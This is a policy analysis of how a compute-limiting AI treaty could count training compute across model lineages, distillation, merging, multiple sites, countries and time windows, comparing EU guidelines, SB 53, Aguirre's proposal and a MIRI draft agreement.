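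This unit can count too much compute when a developer makes several products from one base model. Suppose the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each of five variants took another 5 × 10^23. Each variant has then had 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. But if all five are treated as "the same model", their combined total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests using the lower figure. A treaty should make this explicit by counting, for each variant, only the training that led to it.

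A change of developer causes a bigger problem. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, and the indicative test is using more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose company A releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. But B has added 28 percent of the original compute, so it isn't a provider, and A isn't responsible for what B did. Neither company has the duties that come with crossing the threshold, unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds.

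Several companies can also modify a model in turn. If each compares the training compute it adds with that of the model it received, eight in a row could each add just under a third. Total compute would grow almost tenfold, since (4/3)^8 ≈ 10, without any of them becoming a provider.

SB 53 probably has the same gap, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". A company that adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to another company's 9 × 10^25 FLOP model ends up with a model above California's 10^26 threshold, but has itself used less than a fifth of the total.

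### The lineage

Counting the whole lineage closes this gap, because company B inherits A's 9 × 10^24 FLOP along with the weights. Anthony Aguirre proposes the widest version in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. He would add up a "compute causal graph", meaning every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. An earlier computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

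Aguirre applies the rule recursively. If another model wrote some of the training data, the computation that trained that model counts too, and so does the computation behind that model's own training data. The chain stops where a person has significantly changed the input. The rule therefore covers models that contributed only text, as well as those whose weights were reused.

Such a rule leaves few ways to split training, but it is very broad. Web pages now contain text from chatbots, so a developer who trains on a recent copy of the web might have to add the training compute of every chatbot whose unedited text appears in it. Nobody could calculate that figure. Counting only the lineage of weights is much more practical, because a developer has to get the weights from somewhere and can ask for their training history at the same time.

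Even this narrower count needs an allowance for small experiments on large published models.

For a ban, the lineage of weights looks like the best basic unit to count. Whoever runs the training that takes the total past the limit should be responsible. Data from other models then needs its own rules. How many years back to count is a separate choice.

### Which operations count

After choosing a unit, drafters must decide which computations belong to it. The table compares four texts on this point. The fourth, the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. "No rule" means that the text doesn't specifically address the operation.

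| Operation | European Commission | SB 53 | Aguirre | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | counts | counts | counts | no rule |
| Answers generated in reinforcement learning | probably count | probably count | count | no rule |
| Making private synthetic data | counts | no rule | counts | no rule |
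| Making public synthetic data | doesn't count | no rule | counts, unless a person changed the data significantly | no rule |
| Training the larger model in distillation | doesn't count | no rule | counts | no rule |
| Training models that are later merged | counts | no rule | counts | counts if the developer then trains them together |
| Discarded experiments | mostly don't count | no rule | don't count if a person discarded them | don't count |

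In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If the model writes 16 answers of equal length and the developer trains on only two, generation takes 32 units of computation and training takes 12. A rule that counted only the training would miss 73 percent of this computation.

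The EU guidelines define training compute in two ways, one broad and one narrow. To decide whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, developers count all compute that contributed to its capabilities, which should include the compute used to generate answers. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". On a strict reading, a company that modifies such a model could leave out most of its reinforcement learning compute when it applies the one-third test. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the "reward model" that scores answers. A treaty should use the broad definition throughout and state explicitly that it includes generating answers.

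The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced. This includes the computation for rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, since developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. That is reasonable for text they find on the web, but a developer could publish its own dataset shortly before training on it to keep that compute out of the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sensibly exempts open resources that already existed, but not the developer's own recent releases.

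In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data from the teacher, but not the teacher's own training, even if the same company trained both. This may be the largest omission in the guidelines, because training the teacher can take far more computation than the rest of the project.

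Aguirre adds the teacher's training in full, which has the opposite problem. Under his ban, which starts at 10^27 FLOP, a developer could legally train a teacher with 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP but could not then use it to train a student with another 6 × 10^25, even though the student may well be the weaker model. His example scheme also requires registration with a US agency from 10^25 FLOP. Even a tiny student meant for a phone would inherit a total far above that, so its developer would have to register it.

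New York tried a third approach. Its original RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This avoided the need to add up the compute used to train the two models. New York later dropped the distillation clause when it brought the law closer to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

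Inherited status works well for a licence, because a student model can fall under its teacher's licence. It works less well for a ban, because a developer could train a series of models, each learning from the last, and no student would inherit a violation as long as every teacher was under the limit. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would catch the series, but also many harmless students. A treaty could add it only when the student's own training passes a minimum, such as a tenth of the limit, and let smaller students inherit only their teacher's status.

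Either rule is hard to enforce, because the lack of independent checks that Ansari found extends to distillation.

Developers can merge trained models by averaging their weights. The Commission counts the training behind all the weights that go into the result, and does the same when a developer starts a new model from old weights. This rule should also cover model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and trains it further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses expansion as a loophole, alongside fine-tuning and distillation.

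The Frontier Model Forum recommends a narrower rule, which counts combined models as one if the developer then trains them together. The recommendation doesn't specifically address averaging models without further training, so the rule might not cover a model merged that way. The forum counts models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, separately, which seems right for a limit on training.

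Most of the texts leave out failed and exploratory runs. The Commission excludes computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", and the forum excludes discarded branches of a model. Casper and colleagues count all the computation a project uses, including discarded branches. Under their rule, inspectors don't need to judge which experiments influenced the result, but a laboratory with a large research programme could exceed a limit while training a modest model.

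Competing runs are a harder case. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the best, the other nine affected the outcome in the same way as the 90 rejected samples, which the Commission does count. Aguirre excludes trials that people discard by judgment, which implies that trials discarded by software still count. That distinction will become difficult to apply as AI systems do more of the research. A clearer test would count every run that was a candidate for the final model and exclude runs that only taught the researchers something.

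To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. The Commission and the forum both exclude the extra operations because those operations don't improve the model. The chips still perform them, though, and repeating the whole prediction step raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to eight. An inspector who counts chip operations could therefore honestly arrive at a figure a third higher than the developer's.

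### A lineage sum under two texts

The EU guidelines and Aguirre's proposal both attach duties at 10^25 FLOP, so a single project can show how much their counting rules differ. Suppose a company uses one of its older models, the teacher, to generate private training data, and a program keeps the best tenth. The company then trains a new model from scratch on this data and other text, and finishes with reinforcement learning. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

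| Step | Computation | European Commission | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the teacher | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Generating the data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pretraining the new model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, with generated answers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Experiments that researchers abandoned | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16.7** | **7.5** | **15.7** |

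The new model is 25 percent below the threshold in the EU and 57 percent above it under Aguirre's rule. Nearly all of the difference comes from the teacher model's compute. SB 53 clearly covers only the 6.5 units used for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether it also covers the data.

Small changes to the project can change the EU figure substantially. If the company had started from the teacher's weights instead of only using its outputs, the teacher's 8 units would count and the total would be 15.5. If it had published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 6.5. Aguirre's figure would stay at 15.7 in both cases, so a developer would have less reason to rearrange the project to lower the count.

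An undercount of this size does limited harm when the threshold triggers safety assessments, particularly as the Commission can designate models by other criteria. It would be serious in a treaty that bans training above the threshold.

### Exempting small contributions

Any rule that counts training across a model's successive developers needs an exemption for small modifications. Without one, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model for an evening would need a full history of its weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar exemption for mixtures with low concentrations of certain controlled chemicals.

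The EU's one-third rule works much like a concentration limit and has the same weakness as a limit based on percentage alone. A third of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP model is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold to modify such a model without becoming its provider.

The Commission uses a proportion because a fixed limit is stricter for larger models, which need more computation to train on the same amount of text. For example, by the standard estimate, the 10^23 FLOP post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues allows about 1.7 trillion tokens of further training on a model with 10 billion parameters, but only about 17 billion tokens on one with a trillion. This may be unfair in a law that assigns paperwork, but being stricter with the largest models seems like an advantage in a treaty against dangerous ones.

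American drafters have mostly preferred fixed amounts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's original act covered only developers whose computing costs passed $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall, according to Cooley. Computing operations are a better measure than cost, because prices change and a company can arrange to pay less on paper.

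A fixed exemption for small contributions still needs a limit on their total. If a treaty sets a ban at 10^24 FLOP but ignores contributions of up to 10^22, a hundred exempt contributions could add another 10^24 to a model without changing the official count. The treaty could exempt contributions of up to 10^22 only while they add up to no more than 10^23 for one model. Beyond that total, all of them would count, including the earlier ones. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for Schedule 2A chemicals, where a weak mixture loses its exemption once the yearly amount is large enough.

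The same backstop would fix the 10^23 FLOP post-training limit for models from before the agreement. Suppose three developers work on such a model one after another, each adding 6 × 10^22 FLOP to the previous version. Each run is within the limit, but together they add 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty should apply the limit to the total compute added since it took effect, along the path from the old model to the new one. A thousand hobbyists who each add 10^20 FLOP to their own copies would be unaffected, because no path includes more than one hobbyist's contribution.

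This works only if someone records the small amounts. An exempt developer shouldn't need approval, but should have to add its contribution to a training record distributed with the weights. Many published models will have no such record, and the EU guidelines contain a useful default for them. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute must use a third of the relevant legal threshold as its allowance. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is normally less than a third of the compute used to train the model, so the modifier has the right incentive to find out the original figure.

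Measurement error can also exempt compute, sometimes more than the deliberate exemptions do. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, but this margin covers only simplifications in the calculation. A treaty could accept rough estimates and compare the top of the range with the limit, so that a developer who wants to train close to the limit would have to measure more precisely.

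### Double counting

The compute used to train a base model counts in full toward the total of every model built on it, even if there are hundreds, and the compute used to generate a shared dataset should count the same way. If generating a dataset took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and ten models train on it, the full amount should count toward each model's total, because each benefits from the whole dataset.

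If the shared compute were divided equally among the ten models, a developer could train nine small, useless models on the same data to cut the amount counted toward the important one by 90 percent. This loophole would exist even though equal division would look fairer and keep the total correct.

Double counting can also happen within a single model, most easily in a merger. Suppose two teams start from the same base model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, each adds 10^24, and they average the resulting weights. Adding the two parent models' totals of 7 × 10^24 gives 14 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but this counts the base model's training twice. The correct total is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission requires developers to include the training behind merged weights but doesn't explain how to treat a shared ancestor. Aguirre's causal graph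 avoids the error because each computation appears in it only once.

A treaty can get the same result if every training record gives each run and dataset its own identifying number. The record of the merged model would then list the base twice under one number, and anyone adding up the total could see that the base should be counted only once.

Reporting raises a more practical problem, because a developer with forty variants of one base model could have to file forty nearly identical reports. The Frontier Model Forum suggests reporting only the best variant in each period, for example every six months, by a measure the developer chooses. That would save a lot of paperwork under a transparency law, but under a ban the agency would lack the totals for the other 39 variants, one of which might have had the most training.

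## Adding up compute across sites

If two data centres train the same weights, a limit on the model's total training compute covers the work of both, because all of it belongs to one lineage. Rules on cluster size are harder to apply across sites. They cover hardware that may not have trained anything yet, so they need a test for when chips in different places form one cluster. When a run crosses a border, someone has to report the whole run.

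### How one model trains on many chips

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is called data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different part of a batch of training text. It then calculates how the model's parameters should change, which is called the gradient. The groups exchange and combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. Then they start on the next batch.

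Ordinary training involves an exchange after every batch, and each exchange involves roughly as much data as the model itself. Because of this, training used to have to happen in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second.

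Newer methods require sites to exchange far less data. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then combines its changes with those of the other sites. This cuts the data exchanged by a factor of up to 500, with a small loss of quality. Developers can cut the data further by sending numbers with fewer bits or only the largest changes.

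The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to results that Epoch AI cites. A run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP at eight sites would therefore produce a model about as good as one trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP at a single site. A treaty limit on total operations doesn't need to correct for this, since the split run uses more of its allowance for the same result.

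Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out. Sites that only generate answers occasionally receive new weights and send back text, and their copy of the model can be a few steps old. The startup Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, with answers from more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as the training itself. A rule that added up compute across sites only if they exchanged gradients would have left out 80 percent of the run's total.

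### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two arrangements that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an example of distributed training. For decentralised training they give INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, connected over the internet. (Epoch AI calls both arrangements "decentralized".)

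For an aggregation rule, distributed and decentralised training differ mainly in who knows the total compute. The coordinator of a distributed run plans it and can report all of it, whereas each contributor to a fully decentralised run may know only its own share. But Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet. Most networks still had a central server that combined the updates or an organisation that assigned the work. A treaty can require whoever combines the updates or assigns the work to report the total, though this may stop working if startups in the field reach their goal of removing the central role.

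Decentralised runs are still small by industry standards. At the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the industry's largest runs, but doubted that they would catch up this decade.

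This range is still a concern for a treaty with a low threshold. The bottom is six times the reporting threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the top is 60 percent of the threshold for its ban. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was running at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would reach the ban threshold in about 13 days.

### Multi-site training in practice

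After Gemini Ultra, Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Companies split training across sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. In the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months. Epoch AI worked out how a company could train one model at 23 sites near existing gas power plants, with 10 gigawatts of power in total and 4,800 km of optical fibre linking them. Even if the sites exchanged data after every batch, the distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

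That run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If the work were divided equally, each site would perform about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above every ban threshold in the current treaty proposals. So the largest companies wouldn't get under a threshold by spreading their biggest runs over a few dozen sites. The aggregation rule matters more for runs closer to the threshold.

The largest systems of 2026 already extend beyond one building. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of AI chips in several buildings, "functioning as a single machine". Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase and plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single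 data centres.

Smaller customers can buy the same arrangement. The American provider WhiteFibre links two data centres 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026).

Some governments may soon encourage training across sites too. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that Europe prepare to train large models on chips in several countries. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States, and many of its clusters were too small for the largest models. Pooling would let developers use Europe's existing chips together. If all of these chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days.

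A treaty therefore has to add sites together in a way that honest developers can follow.

### Three tests for joining sites

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips in different machines count together toward the covered-cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents if they meet any of three tests:

- they are physically co-located;
- the total bandwidth between the machines is more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
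- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The American Executive Order 14110, now revoked, was much narrower. Its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second applied only to machines in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 Gbit/s. A developer could have trained one model across two data centres with 60,000 H100s each without either passing the cluster threshold, though the order's separate threshold for models could still have applied.

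The table shows how the three tests in the draft would treat five cases if each were the only test.

| Case | Closeness | Speed above 25 Gbit/s | Working together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's linked buildings in Ohio | joined, if one campus counts as one place | joined | joined |
| WhiteFibre's two data centres, with one customer training on both | separate | joined | joined |
| Contributors on different continents, training one model over slow connections | separate | separate | joined |
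| Two university laboratories with a fast link and unrelated projects | separate | joined | separate |
| Three unconnected servers in one building, with different owners | joined | separate | separate |

**Closeness** is the easiest test to check, since an inspector needs only an address and a chip count. In the draft's example, three servers with eight H100s each in the same building form a covered cluster, even if they are not connected. The test has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement of "one operational control".

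The draft doesn't define "co-located", and any fixed distance would be arbitrary. Google has three data centre sites about 15 miles from each other around Omaha and another about 50 miles away, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. A limit of 20 miles would group the first three and leave out the fourth, even if Google trained one model at all four. In an area with many data centres, the same limit would group clusters belonging to unrelated companies.

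**Connection speed** is a more direct test of whether sites can train together, because they must exchange data to do so. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would not form a covered cluster by accident.

Low-communication methods have weakened this test, because two sites with a connection below the limit may still be working together. On Epoch AI's assumptions for DeepSeek-V3, exchanging updates over a 25 Gbit/s link would take almost 13 years in total if the sites did it at every step, but about nine days if they did it every 500 steps.

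A fast connection between two sites doesn't show that they are working together. Many universities and companies have links above 25 Gbit/s for ordinary data. Under the draft, two laboratories with 10 H100s each would become a covered cluster if their campus network was fast enough, whatever they used the chips for. The draft also doesn't specify whether the 25 Gbit/s threshold applies to the link's capacity or to the traffic on it. Capacity is easier to inspect, but traffic is better evidence of joint work.

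Connection speed may be more useful as a safeguard than as a test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting how much data can enter and leave a set of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which involves little data, but they couldn't contribute efficiently to a training run elsewhere. Owners who accepted such a limit could have their chips counted separately. The limit would have to be low enough to account for the newer training methods.

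**Working together** is the only one of the three tests that covers all three joint runs in the table and leaves out both unrelated cases. It doesn't depend on distance or on current network technology. Its disadvantage is that the sites' addresses and the cables between them don't show whether their chips are working together.

### The April 2026 amendment

MIRI changed the definition of a covered cluster because its original ban on distributed training was hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original text already banned such training on unregistered clusters, because they would be "networked to perform workloads together". But if inspectors found one small set of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

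MIRI simulated this kind of training by extrapolating from published experiments. It found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using clusters too small to require monitoring, at a cost that would be unappealing but not prohibitive (*Summary*, 2026).

The amendment adds a limit on memory. A set of chips is now covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing rate or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, so the change affects only chips with more memory relative to their speed than an H100. For example, nine chips with the speed of an H100 and twice its memory would form a covered cluster, where the old text required 17.

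Limiting memory makes sense because in data parallelism each site has to hold a copy of the model. MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and raises the number of sites needed fivefold, any of which inspectors might discover.

The memory limit lowers the size at which some sites have to register on their own, so fewer cases depend on the test of whether sites are working together, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether two sites belong together. The approach is reasonable as long as the limit on a single site can be low enough without covering ordinary users.

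The amended agreement still has drafting problems. Its registration article describes covered clusters only by computing capacity, as the original definition did. A set of chips with a rate of 10 H100-equivalents and 2,000 GB of memory is a covered cluster under the new definition, but it also fits the article's description of chips that may stay outside monitored facilities. The definition also covers "any set of AI chips" above the limit, which, read literally, includes 17 H100s in 17 different cities. The rest of the agreement shows that this isn't intended, but a treaty should apply the joining tests to every kind of set.

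MIRI published the draft in November 2025 and had to amend this definition within five months, so a treaty needs a quick way to update its technical limits. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. The power to make immediate changes should explicitly include the bandwidth and memory figures.

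### Is a test of joint work too vague?

A company has to know in advance whether its clusters count as one, and the phrase "workloads together" doesn't make that clear. Two data centres that run the same chatbot share a workload but aren't training anything. A site that stores backup copies of a model is connected to the training but adds no computation. If the company can't tell which rule applies, it may register far too much, or it may choose whichever reading suits it, as governments have done with the chemical convention's wording on plants.

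Drafters can answer much of this objection by defining joint work more precisely. Two sites could count as one for a training run if the results computed at one help change the weights that the other is training. Those results would include gradients, updated weights and answers generated for reinforcement learning. Backups and ordinary chatbot traffic would fall outside the definition. The developer's engineers would know whether two sites met it, because they have to set up the exchange.

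Even a precise definition leaves the problem of proof, which the treaty could address with presumptions based on distance and connection speed. Chips that are close together or have a fast connection would count as one cluster unless the owner showed that they worked separately. For distant sites with slow connections, inspectors would have to show that they worked together. This would let the two university laboratories keep separate counts without letting a company avoid a combined count by moving its servers apart. MIRI's draft is stricter because meeting any one of its tests is conclusive. That may suit hardware registration, where missing a cluster is worse than registering one unnecessarily, but it would be a poor way to add up the compute used for a model.

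*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a broader objection, that training at several sites could defeat compute thresholds altogether. It points out that developers can avoid a customer-identification rule with a threshold for each data centre by dividing the run into a few parts and staying below the threshold at every facility. This is a good argument against thresholds that apply to each facility separately. It is weaker against a limit on a model's total training compute, because a run that exceeds the limit is still a violation when divided, though it is harder to detect.

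How much harder it is to track compute spread across several sites depends on the threshold. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies had enough compute across all their data centres to train the most advanced models. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases however many sites they used. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Far more than a dozen organisations have that many chips, so a treaty with a low threshold can't rely on tracking a short list of owners.

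### Sites in different countries

When a run takes place in several countries, each government may see only part of it. Suppose a developer trains one model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP in country A, 5 × 10^23 in B and 4 × 10^23 in C. The total, 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is 50 percent above the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If each government reports only the training on its own territory, the treaty's agency receives three reports of runs below the threshold. If each reports the whole run, the agency may count three illegal runs.

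The draft requires a state to report any large training run by the state itself or "any entity within its jurisdiction". If a company based in country A trains on chips in country B, this duty could fall on either country. A has jurisdiction over the developer, while B has jurisdiction over the data centre and perhaps over a local subsidiary. Both might report the run, or each might leave it to the other.

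The best choice for the main declaration is the state where the coordinator is based, because only the coordinator knows the plan for the whole run. The states that host the chips should file their own shorter declarations, since they are the ones that can send someone to count the hardware. A shared number for the run would connect the two kinds of declaration:

1. Before training starts, the coordinator's state declares the planned total and lists all the sites. The agency gives the run a number.
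2. Each host state declares the compute used on its territory under that number.
3. The agency adds up the host states' figures and compares the sum with both the planned total and the legal limit.

Suppose the plan is for 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with 4 × 10^23 in A, 3 × 10^23 in B and 2 × 10^23 in C. If C's declaration doesn't arrive, the sum is 7 × 10^23 and the agency knows to look for the rest in C. If all three countries report but B declares 5 × 10^23, the sum is 1.1 × 10^24 and the run is over the limit, although no country's part exceeds it alone. For long runs, host states would have to report at intervals during training.

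The number could be the one that identifies the run in the model's training record, so that a later developer who builds on the model counts every site exactly once. The declarations would also need common rules on number formats and reporting dates. Without these rules, they would be mismatched as often as chemical trade figures are.

Other parts of the draft's article on training seem to be written for runs at a single location. For runs that need approval, American and Chinese inspectors must be "physically present at the training facility". A run at 23 sites would presumably need inspectors at all of them, or a rule on which sites they could check remotely.

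A state that discovers an illegal run also has to halt it, but it can stop only the chips on its own territory. Google DeepMind (2026) tested a system called Decoupled DiLoCo that trains a model on separate "islands" of chips, so that a failure in one place doesn't interrupt the others. In the tests, training continued even after whole islands were lost, so an order to one country may not stop a run. The agency should be required to send a pause order to every host state at once, which it can do only if it knows which sites share the run's number.

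The European proposal would be an early test of such rules. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend simplifying and harmonising regulation across borders, including clarifying how data protection and sovereignty laws apply to the data that sites exchange during training. They also expect pooling to make it easier to involve countries outside the EU. If those countries and the EU states all joined a compute treaty, one pooled run could require declarations from a dozen governments.

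Compute in countries outside the treaty should count too. Otherwise, a developer in a member state could do 60 percent of the training in a non-member state and report only the remaining 40 percent. No host government would confirm the compute used abroad, so the coordinator's state would have to get the figures from the developer and could refuse permission if it couldn't check them. The agency would have even less information if the coordinator were also outside the treaty. Member states would then have to require their own data centres and contributors to declare any work they did for a foreign run.

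## Adding up compute over time

A treaty's counting window is the period over which it adds up computation before comparing the total with a limit. When a developer continues training from an old checkpoint, whether the two stages count together depends on this window.

### Four counting windows

The simplest window is the calendar year, which the Chemical Weapons Convention uses. A rolling period covers any 12 consecutive months. A look-back covers the current year and several earlier ones. The longest window is the whole life of the model lineage.

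The table applies these windows to four ways of training one model under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Amounts are in units of 10^23 FLOP, so the limit is 10. Each cell gives the highest total in any one window, in bold if it is over the limit. The look-back covers three calendar years, including the current one.

| Training schedule | Calendar year | Rolling 12 months | Three-year look-back | Whole lineage |
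| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 in December 2028, 6 in January 2029 | 6 | **12** | **12** | **12** |
| 6 in January 2028, 6 in March 2029 | 6 | 6 | **12** | **12** |
| 6 in 2028, 6 in 2031 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **12** |
| 5 every year from 2028 to 2033 | 5 | 5 | **15** | **30** |

Adding up compute by calendar year leaves the same gap as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A developer could use just under the annual limit in December and again in January, putting almost 2 × 10^24 FLOP into a model within two months. The rule requires little paperwork, since developers report only one figure per model each year.

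A rolling 12-month period stops developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting training across two calendar years, but a developer who waits slightly more than a year still starts again from zero. A rolling period also requires dated records, because old training drops out of the total. Monthly figures would be enough if the treaty added up 13 calendar months, since a 12-month period that begins mid-month overlaps 13 of them.

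The look-back in the table adds the three years together, unlike the chemical convention's. A developer can still avoid it by pausing for two full calendar years, or by training steadily at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP a year, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 in a decade. Developers would have to keep three years of records for every model, including shelved ones.

Only the lineage window counts all four schedules in full. The EU's guidelines already count compute in roughly this way when a provider changes its own model.

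The records have to last as long as the model does, but they can be short. Each run needs one entry with its identifying number, dates and total operations. The treaty's agency should keep a copy, because the developer may no longer exist when someone resumes training the model.

Calendar years still make sense for national totals of computation, which governments have to compare with one another.

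### Fitting the window to the cluster limit

The largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, at 16 H100-equivalents, can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year:

1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This rate is realistic. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains in 8-bit at half the rated speed reaches it. The draft counts those 8-bit operations in full.

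The cluster therefore reaches the 10^24 ban threshold after two years. With a one-year window it would never reach it, as the last row of the table shows. Its owner could train one model for ten years, giving it 5 × 10^24 FLOP, without breaking the limit. A drafter can find the minimum window with a division:

minimum window = limit on total compute ÷ rate of the largest unmonitored cluster

The minimum for this draft is two years. A lineage window is always long enough.

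By the same calculation, the draft's other limits fit the cluster size less well. Sixteen H100-equivalents reach the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in about a week. They reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of models from before the agreement, in 73 days, which is a thin margin because those models include the most capable starting points. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the cluster limit to 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision, which would double both times.

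### How long a run can usefully last

If nobody trained a model for more than a year, a one-year window would lose little. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that there is a maximum length worth attempting. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If the computing rate that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years yields computation in proportion to

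L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run, in years, is L = 1/g, where g is the yearly growth rate. Counting only improvements in chips, g is 0.281 and the best length is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, and including them shortens the best length to 1.2 years. If budgets are growing too, it falls to 6.5 months. A case added in May 2026, in which the developer also installs new hardware during the run, gives 10.2 months.

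Epoch AI later updated the inputs and got a maximum of 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). It found that the length of the longest runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach this maximum around May 2027. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch researcher wrote that recent large runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, often took up to 90 days.

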